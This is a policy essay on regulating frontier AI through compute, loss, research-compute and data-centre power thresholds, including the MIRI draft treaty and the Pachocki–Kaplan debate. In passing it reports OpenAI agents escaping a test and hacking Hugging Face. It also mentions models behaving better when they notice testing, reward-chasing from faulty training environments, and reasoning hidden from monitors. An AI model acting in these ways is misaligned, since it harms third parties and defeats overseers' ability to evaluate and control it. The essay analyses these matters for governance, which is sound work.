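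The highest prominent estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the least compute yet used to train a model to each level of capability and measures how fast that minimum falls. It then averages the results using subjective weights for the levels. Figures in the comments on the LessWrong version show gains of only 16 to 26 times a year for three of the levels. The data also exclude proprietary models whose training compute is unknown outside the company. The method measures how little compute followers need to catch up, so the estimate probably includes gains from what they learn from the leaders' models.

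There may be no single value of g. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. The rest seems to come largely from methods that help big training runs much more than small ones. They attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. One was the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

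Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's compute savings can grow with scale. The mixture-of-experts design might save only a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but three-quarters in one of 10²⁵. If savings do grow this way, a small laboratory gains less from published advances than the headline efficiency figures suggest, while developers near a legal threshold gain a lot. Measured efficiency might also improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

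A g between 3 and 10 seems a reasonable working assumption for a regulator, but recent values may be higher. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, although more compute could explain part of the acceleration.

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for g and concludes that thresholds will have to fall. It warns that compute rules would stop working altogether if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single H100 running for a year does about 1.3 × 10²² operations. If g stayed at 3, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would need only that much compute in about eight years, or in about four if g stayed at 10. These estimates are probably too short if efficiency gains are smaller in small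 runs.

### Reinforcement learning

Even without general progress in algorithms, some ways of using compute add far more capability per operation than others. Reinforcement learning is the best-documented case. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding reinforcement learning and letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

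DeepSeek published a similar result for R1-Zero. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

California and the EU count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they count each operation the same as any other. A developer that has used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining can add a tenth as much reinforcement learning and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁵, still under the 10²⁶ threshold. If developers come to use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, more models will cross that threshold. But Anthropic's disclosure included reinforcement learning, and most of its 2026 models still used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

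### Distillation and model expansion

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can save a lot of compute. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 3 per cent of the compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the American and European thresholds. BERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio for a frontier model could be quite different.

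Developers now use the technique routinely. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth. Training on text written by another model can have a similar effect. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, and much of the text's value came from the stronger model that wrote it, GPT-4o. The EU's rule counts the compute used to generate the text but not the compute used to train GPT-4o.

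Model expansion is another way to reuse a smaller model. The developer trains the smaller model first, then enlarges it and continues the training, so the early stages take less compute. Suppose a developer trains a model of 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, enlarges it to 400 billion parameters, and trains it on another 10 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, each stage takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 4.8 × 10²⁵. Training at full size from the start would have taken 7.2 × 10²⁵, so expansion saves a third if the enlarged model turns out as good, which is not guaranteed. If somebody else trained the starting model and the developer leaves out that training, the count falls to 2.4 × 10²⁵.

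Distillation requires somebody to train the teacher first, which helps regulators. If a threshold covers the teacher, they have a chance to study its capabilities before copies that take less compute to train appear. They lose that chance if the teacher is in a country without such a rule, or if the developer keeps it secret.

### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better when its user pays for more computation. It can reason at greater length, try a problem many times or use tools such as a web browser. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 20 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

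1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

Letting a model try a problem many times helps most when a computer can check the answers, as it can with a mathematical proof or an attempt to break into a test server. The repeated tries do not add to the model's training compute.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American order took account of computation at the time of use. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model could compute more for each answer, though this hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement. o1's gains came partly from reasoning for longer, so some of the improvement in its test scores should be attributed to computation at the time of use rather than to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that o3, a later OpenAI model, did significantly better with tools than without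 them.

This cost recurs with every use, while a training run is paid for once. A criminal group with a stolen model might not be able to afford thousands of attempts, while a government could, and training compute doesn't measure how much either can spend.

### What compute can still tell a regulator

The case for using compute as a measure of capability begins with scaling laws, the regular patterns in how a model's pretraining loss falls as developers use more compute. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) helped establish them. The laws hold for a given training method, so a developer who repeats the method with ten times the compute can expect a better model. They don't predict how developers with different methods will compare, or exactly which abilities will appear.

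Epoch AI regards training compute as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. It has also estimated models' compute from their scores. For models whose true compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate was 4.6 times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2 and about two-thirds of the true figure for Llama 3 405B. The link is fairly close, given that the models' compute varied by more than a factor of 30. However, Epoch AI excluded models with a lot of reasoning training and used only fairly recent, efficient models for comparison. The test therefore shows that compute tracks capability among models built in similar ways, but it leaves out much of what has changed since.

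Kaplan agrees that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use it to test new algorithms, generate training text and run reinforcement learning, as 机器之心 reports. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and lists compute for experiments among the things needed to find them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so that sum would pay for about 70 of them. Much of it went on other things, including serving customers, but a company with that budget is plainly at the frontier even if none of its runs crosses the threshold.

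A trigger only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute. Nesov's reasoning also suggests that even a large gain in efficiency need not immediately put the strongest models below a threshold. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods developed since are three times as efficient, a model of its level still takes 10²⁶ FLOP, though the compute figure for Fable 5 and the efficiency gain are both guesses.

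### Have developers stayed below the line on purpose?

If developers were limiting training compute to avoid the law, models should bunch just below the thresholds, as English ambulance times and Chinese energy savings bunched at their targets. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of mid-2025 is the obvious place to look for this.

Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only two exceed 10²⁶: Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The next highest is GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, so models do not cluster just below the American threshold. Six models lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold, whereas developers trying to avoid it would have stayed below.

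This is weak evidence that nobody avoided the thresholds. The list leaves out models that Epoch AI believes are below 10²⁵ FLOP, which is where models would cluster if developers were staying under that threshold. The estimates are also too rough to show a cluster clearly, since a model that actually took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily appear anywhere between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI calculated 8.4 × 10²⁴ for Inflection-2.5 but recorded 10²⁵ because the model outperformed a predecessor trained with that much. The EU's duties began only in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so developers planned nearly all of these models before they had much reason to stay under the thresholds. A convincing test would need developers' own figures from after those dates.

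No developer appears to have admitted to shrinking a training run for legal reasons, and no leaked document seems to show it. But a developer close to the threshold has a clear incentive to do so. If g is 3, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to just below 10²⁵ means losing the equivalent of about a month of algorithmic progress, which may be worth it to avoid the EU's upper tier. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ would have to give up four-fifths of its compute, which would hurt its product much more.

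Anthropic's models look more like a case of drift than of deliberate avoidance. The company says it needed less compute because its methods improved, and it is asking for a threshold that would cover more of its models. If even one of them exceeds 10²⁶ operations, keeping the others below the threshold would spare the company little more than some release reports.

### Misses and false alarms

Comparing Epoch AI's compute estimates with the capability scores of Ho and colleagues shows both kinds of error at the European threshold:

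| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.26 |
| o3-mini | probably below 10²⁵ | 2.29 |
| o4-mini | probably below 10²⁵ | 2.47 |

The best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year on this scale, so o4-mini, a small OpenAI model with a lot of reasoning training, is more than a year and a half of progress ahead of GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 is above the threshold and o4-mini probably isn't. Benchmarks favour reasoning models, which are strong at mathematics and programming, and small models usually know fewer facts. But mathematics and programming matter a good deal for some of the risks regulators worry about, such as cyberattacks.

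According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left one incident outside regulation. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state may not have meant the compute threshold, because the law requires reports only for sufficiently serious incidents. So this case doesn't clearly show that a lower compute threshold would have helped.

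False alarms are easier to count. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Two of them, GPT-4 and Inflection-2, dated from 2023 and were well behind newer models by then. Three others, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, were video generators, which can do harm, for instance by making convincing fakes, but can't help anyone write malicious software. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out, so it was unsure about 40 per cent of the 55 candidates.

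The number of false alarms will grow as computing gets cheaper. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, while models below it can have capabilities that were once rare. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms but miss more efficient models, and lowering it would do the opposite.

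## Proposed ceilings on training compute and pretraining loss

Some researchers and AI companies want limits that no developer may cross, at least until safety work has caught up. Such a ceiling gives developers a much stronger reason to distort the measurement than a trigger does. Suppose a company would earn $400 million more from a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP than from one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. If exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP only triggers tests and reports that cost $4 million, the company saves $4 million by hiding the larger run, but if 10²⁴ FLOP is a ceiling, it gains $400 million by hiding it.

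Disputes about what to count also matter more under a ceiling. How the rules treat an abandoned run or synthetic data may determine whether a developer can train a model at all, not just whether it has to file a report.

### A draft treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. The main rule depends on training compute:

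| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | the coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |

The draft also sets separate limits on later training, so a developer could not keep improving an old model indefinitely without starting a new one.

This ceiling is a tenth of the EU's trigger and a hundredth of California's, and a run that reaches it costs only about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes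 that the effects of later training and of computation during use are poorly understood, and that the rules for counting FLOP still need work.

To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would need about five years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²². The chip rule would therefore work well for enforcing the ceiling but poorly for the lower threshold, so the coalition would have to rely more on informants and intelligence agencies to find small unapproved runs.

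The draft treaty would also prohibit research that would make general-purpose models more capable, but exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Without such a ban, if efficiency tripled every year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after the next, and eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. To enforce the ban, inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the prohibited research.

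The research ban is a big addition to a rule based on counting. An inspector can count chips, but someone has to judge whether a new training method is a step towards superintelligence, and a researcher can develop an idea without using many chips. Without the ban, though, developers could soon train more capable models under the same ceiling. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match R1 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP about 15 months after its release in January 2025, so that level of capability may already fit under the ceiling.

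*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti helped write, also centers on a ban on AI systems above a compute threshold. Some advocates would add a limit on how fast a finished model may run, to cover computation that a training ceiling misses. Another proposal would count the compute of every earlier model that a new model builds on toward the new model's total, which would stop two companies from splitting a large run between them.

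### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of the computing that goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The usual formula for the loss is:

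loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in a test text of n tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 2, the same as for a random choice between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

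Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects the main ways of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

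The first limit could apply soon. An unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's released models had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 after about four months.

A loss limit has an advantage over a FLOP ceiling because it accounts for gains in pretraining efficiency. If a new algorithm produces a better model from the same compute, the loss falls and the model comes closer to the limit. Unlike many benchmarks, loss also doesn't saturate, and a developer can check it before reinforcement learning begins.

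Comparing losses between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 200, the first reports a loss per token of 1.2 and the second 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, provided both companies used the same test text. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were easy and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule.

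### What the loss does not show

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's losses too, but argued against relying on loss as the limit. His main evidence came from OpenAI's own models. He compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports these figures:

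| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning helped raise the score by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Anthropic measures loss on different text, so its losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan concludes a model's loss tends to indicate the least it can do but not the most.

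Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but probably not much else that OpenAI released in that time. This is a serious problem for a limit based on loss alone, but less of one for Pachocki's proposal, which also includes unspecified "other measurements".

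### Making a model look worse

Soviet managers had to make their output look larger, whereas a developer under a loss limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. Kaplan thinks the developer would sacrifice almost nothing by doing this. It could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) falls near the end of pretraining, train the model partly on another objective, or test the model on text formatted differently from its training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning. Customers would not object, because they never see the loss.

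Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of a capable model with a high loss. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. A subtler version might work better. If a developer teaches its model to give one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion instead of one half, the average loss rises by about 0.02. OpenAI's loss has recently been falling by that much every seven weeks.

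Auditors could look for tricks like these by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to see whether its loss quickly falls. But Larsen and colleagues say it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a developer might have good technical reasons to train on something other than predicting the next token.

A FLOP ceiling is harder to game in this respect, since using less compute usually weakens the model. Kaplan argues that a limit on index scores is also harder to game, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. That seems right for models on sale but is less convincing for models used only internally, because a company could keep their scores down during tests without disappointing customers.

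### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, which the limit would not cover.

Kaplan thinks this could make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach the model to chase its score, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. He also compared four Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. They scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest.

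The comparison is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, and the best-scoring one, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the test. Lower loss also has a danger. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. Developers have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning, so a pretraining limit would speed up a shift that is happening anyway.

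Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add index scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results.

### Would an imperfect limit still help?

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a simple limit in which developers agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss for at least a few months. They prefer other ways of slowing AI down, but would support this one if a reasonable third party enforced it. They argue that serious gaming would probably be discovered, and that developers could then improve the rule. The limit is incomplete because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but that isn't harmful unless the limit crowds out better rules.

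They worry more that progress would build up during the pause. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, even if they could not use them in a large pretraining run. If efficiency tripled in a year, a developer could apply the whole gain as soon as the limit ended. Someone could also steal the algorithms and use them sooner.

Larsen and colleagues reply that stored-up progress is a net loss only if the faster growth afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. This is a good answer if developers merely catch up with where they would have been, because the world has still had extra time to prepare. It is weaker if a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than a gradual rise. The delay may also be shorter than it looks. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone might be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could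 then build smarter models despite the limit.

### Limiting compute for research

Another proposal is to cap the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours and a description of the work. The company would adjust for the power of different chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals once an auditor has checked them. In one of the paper's examples, the share for capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

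Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. Growth in total compute may explain why the delay would not be longer. If a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year, 15 per cent of the new total is 60 per cent of the old one, not far below the 66 per cent it was using before the cap. China's energy-intensity targets had a similar weakness, since a province could meet its target while using more energy.

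It is hard to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. A company might test a model for dangerous behaviour and then use the transcripts to train a better one. It might let a subsidiary buy access as a "customer" and do research there. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities and that experts can apply consistently. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does, but it would leave no room for safety research or outside customers. They settle for a narrower one that counts doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignores jobs that use little compute.

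Dean and Larsen admit that basic logging would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15 per cent could be using 21. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research needs this kind of accounting, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This includes limits that do not mention compute, such as a ban on using the newest models for research.

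IFP, an American think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move resources away from automated AI research only after that research passes a danger threshold. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but it requires officials to recognise the danger in time.

### When a limit is better than a charge

Instead of setting a limit, a government could charge companies for each unit of compute they use. Martin Weitzman, the economist who analysed the Soviet bonus scheme, compared the two approaches in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). The regulator in his model doesn't know exactly how much it costs companies to cut back. With a limit, the regulator is sure of the quantity but not the cost. With a charge, companies cut back until the next unit would cost them more than the charge, so the quantity is uncertain. The average advantage of the charge is:

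Δ = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the cost of cutting one more unit, c is how steeply that cost rises as companies cut more, and b is how steeply the benefit of cutting another unit falls. If b is larger than c, Δ is negative and the limit is better.

Suppose the regulator's best guess is that companies should cut 10 units of compute, and that the tenth unit would cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm. The true cost of each unit is equally likely to be $3 million higher or lower than expected, so σ² is 9. If c is 1 and b is 4, companies facing a charge of $10 million a unit cut 7 units when costs are high and 13 when they are low, while companies under a limit always cut 10. The formula gives −13.5, so the limit is better by $13.5 million on average. If c is 4 and b is 1, the charge is better by about $0.8 million on average.

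A limit is therefore attractive if a little more compute could suddenly make AI far more dangerous, and a charge if harm grows gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends both a hard cap on research compute, to guard against sudden risks such as misalignment, and a progressive tax below the cap, for harms that grow gradually. A separate cap on each training run would make evasion harder.

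Weitzman's result assumes that the regulator limits the quantity that causes the harm, but training compute is only a proxy for that quantity. If training efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, a run at the ceiling two years from now would match a run 9 to 100 times as large today. The ceiling would fix the amount of compute, but the danger could vary more than tenfold depending on the rate of improvement, so the regulator would lose the certainty that made a limit better than a charge. A charge per FLOP would not solve this, because it would tax an efficient run less than a wasteful one that produced the same model.

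## Electricity and data-centre size as triggers for AI oversight

A developer can keep the number of operations in a training run secret, but the data centre running it needs land, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Some researchers and legislators propose using a data centre's size to decide where AI inspectors should look. Governments already set rules for data centres based on their electrical power, but most of these rules serve energy policy and don't cover what the computers are doing.

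### Rules written for energy policy

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on any data centre whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The reports include figures for energy, water, floor area and data volumes, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved*. Officials can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential, and the public sees only national and EU totals.

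A 500-kilowatt site can run about 400 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need about two years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. So the EU's energy database should already list nearly every European site that could train a model in the upper tier of the AI Act. Officials would still have to ask each operator what it was running.

In the United States, most comparable measures are still bills. Harder's *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (2026) describes a Senate energy bill that would charge large new sites for the costs they impose on the power system. By late November the Senate had passed what appears to be the same bill, according to Vincent's *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would require reports on electricity and water, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI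 Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a similar House bill. The White House's 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* uses a power threshold to determine which projects get help.

| Measure | Power threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | 500 kW of computing equipment | yearly report |
| Senate energy bill | 20 MW, new sites | the site pays its costs to the power system |
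| Warner's bill | 25 MW | yearly report, and an estimate 180 days before opening |
| House bill | 50 MW | yearly environmental report |
| White House order | more than 100 MW of new AI load | possible loans, grants and tax incentives |

Reaching the last threshold brings a benefit, so a company planning a 95-megawatt site has a reason to make it slightly bigger. The Senate bill would instead give a company planning 21 megawatts a reason to make its site slightly smaller.

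Warner's bill doesn't mention AI inspectors, but it would also help them. Officials could ask the electricity company to confirm an operator's figures, and confidentiality agreements could not stop the company from answering. The company charges for the power it supplies, so it has little reason to understate the amount.

### Power usage effectiveness

Operators in the EU also report power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of how much energy a data centre spends on cooling and other overheads:

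PUE = total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A lower figure is better, and 1 would mean no overheads at all. PUE is useful for comparing two cooling systems that serve the same computers. It is a poor target, because an operator can also change the bottom of the fraction. Suppose a site makes one of two changes and does the same computing as before:

| | Computing equipment | Overheads | Total | PUE |
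|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.0 GWh | 3.0 GWh | 13.0 GWh | 1.30 |
| With more efficient servers | 5.0 GWh | 2.0 GWh | 7.0 GWh | 1.40 |
| With a warmer room | 10.6 GWh | 2.5 GWh | 13.1 GWh | 1.24 |

More efficient servers nearly halve the site's energy use, but its PUE gets worse because the overheads shrink by a smaller proportion than the computing load. Letting the room warm up saves cooling energy but makes the fans inside the servers work harder. Those fans usually count as computing equipment, so the PUE improves while the site uses more energy. Operators will have more reason to care about these effects if the EU adopts the public rating scheme for data centres that the European Commission (2026) has drafted.

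PUE also affects how much computing a power threshold allows. A 45-megawatt site has 30 megawatts for its computers if its PUE is 1.5, but about 41 if its PUE is 1.1. A power threshold for AI oversight should therefore count only the power of the computing equipment, as the EU's energy rule does.

### From operations to megawatts

To convert a compute threshold into electricity, a regulator has to assume which chip is used, what share of its peak speed it reaches and how long the run lasts. On H100s operating at 40 per cent of peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours.

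With its share of the server, networking and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts:

69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 97 GWh

Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, that comes to 45 megawatts, enough for about 32,000 chips.

The same calculation gives quite different answers for the generations of Nvidia chips before and after the H100. The power figures below are Nvidia's for complete systems, plus about a tenth for overheads:

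| Chip | Useful FLOP/s | Power per chip | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power over 90 days | FLOP from 45 MW in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 kW | 200 GWh | 93 MW | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| H100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 kW | 97 GWh | 45 MW | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 kW | 50 GWh | 23 MW | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

Chip generations have come about two years apart, and each has roughly doubled the computation per megawatt. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, a site with the same power can do the equivalent of about 18 times as much computation after two years. A fixed power threshold therefore becomes outdated faster than a fixed FLOP threshold, which is affected only by algorithmic progress.

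The conversion is rough even for a single chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes about 1 kilowatt per H100, which would lower the 45 megawatts to 32. A developer could also do the run at 20 megawatts by taking about 200 days.

### Triggers based on the speed of a cluster

Executive Order 14110 had reporting triggers for both models and computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster met the trigger if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

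At their peak 16-bit speed, about 100,000 H100s reach the order's trigger of 10²⁰ operations per second, and they would draw about 140 megawatts. The order did not specify a precision, and at the chips' 8-bit speed 50,000 would be enough. At 16-bit speed, the 45-megawatt cluster in the example reaches only a third of the trigger, although it can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That gap did little harm, because the developer had to report such a run anyway.

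With Blackwell chips, a cluster reaches 10²⁰ operations per second at about 72 megawatts. As chips improve, a trigger set in FLOP/s covers physically smaller sites, while one set in megawatts lets each site do more computing before it triggers oversight.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that before the order was revoked, it had at least shown that this kind of reporting was administratively practical, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to mislead officials. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, one bill now before Congress would create a public registry of frontier models, but the registry would not cover the sites.

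Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) uses power partly for AI oversight, but as a ceiling on what can be built. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes several laws, including one requiring federal approval of AI products before release. The moratorium would cover a site if it was used for AI at scale, or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and either had liquid cooling or could supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The rack test is sensible because racks of AI chips draw far more power than most racks of ordinary servers. The Energy Department could inspect sites to check compliance.

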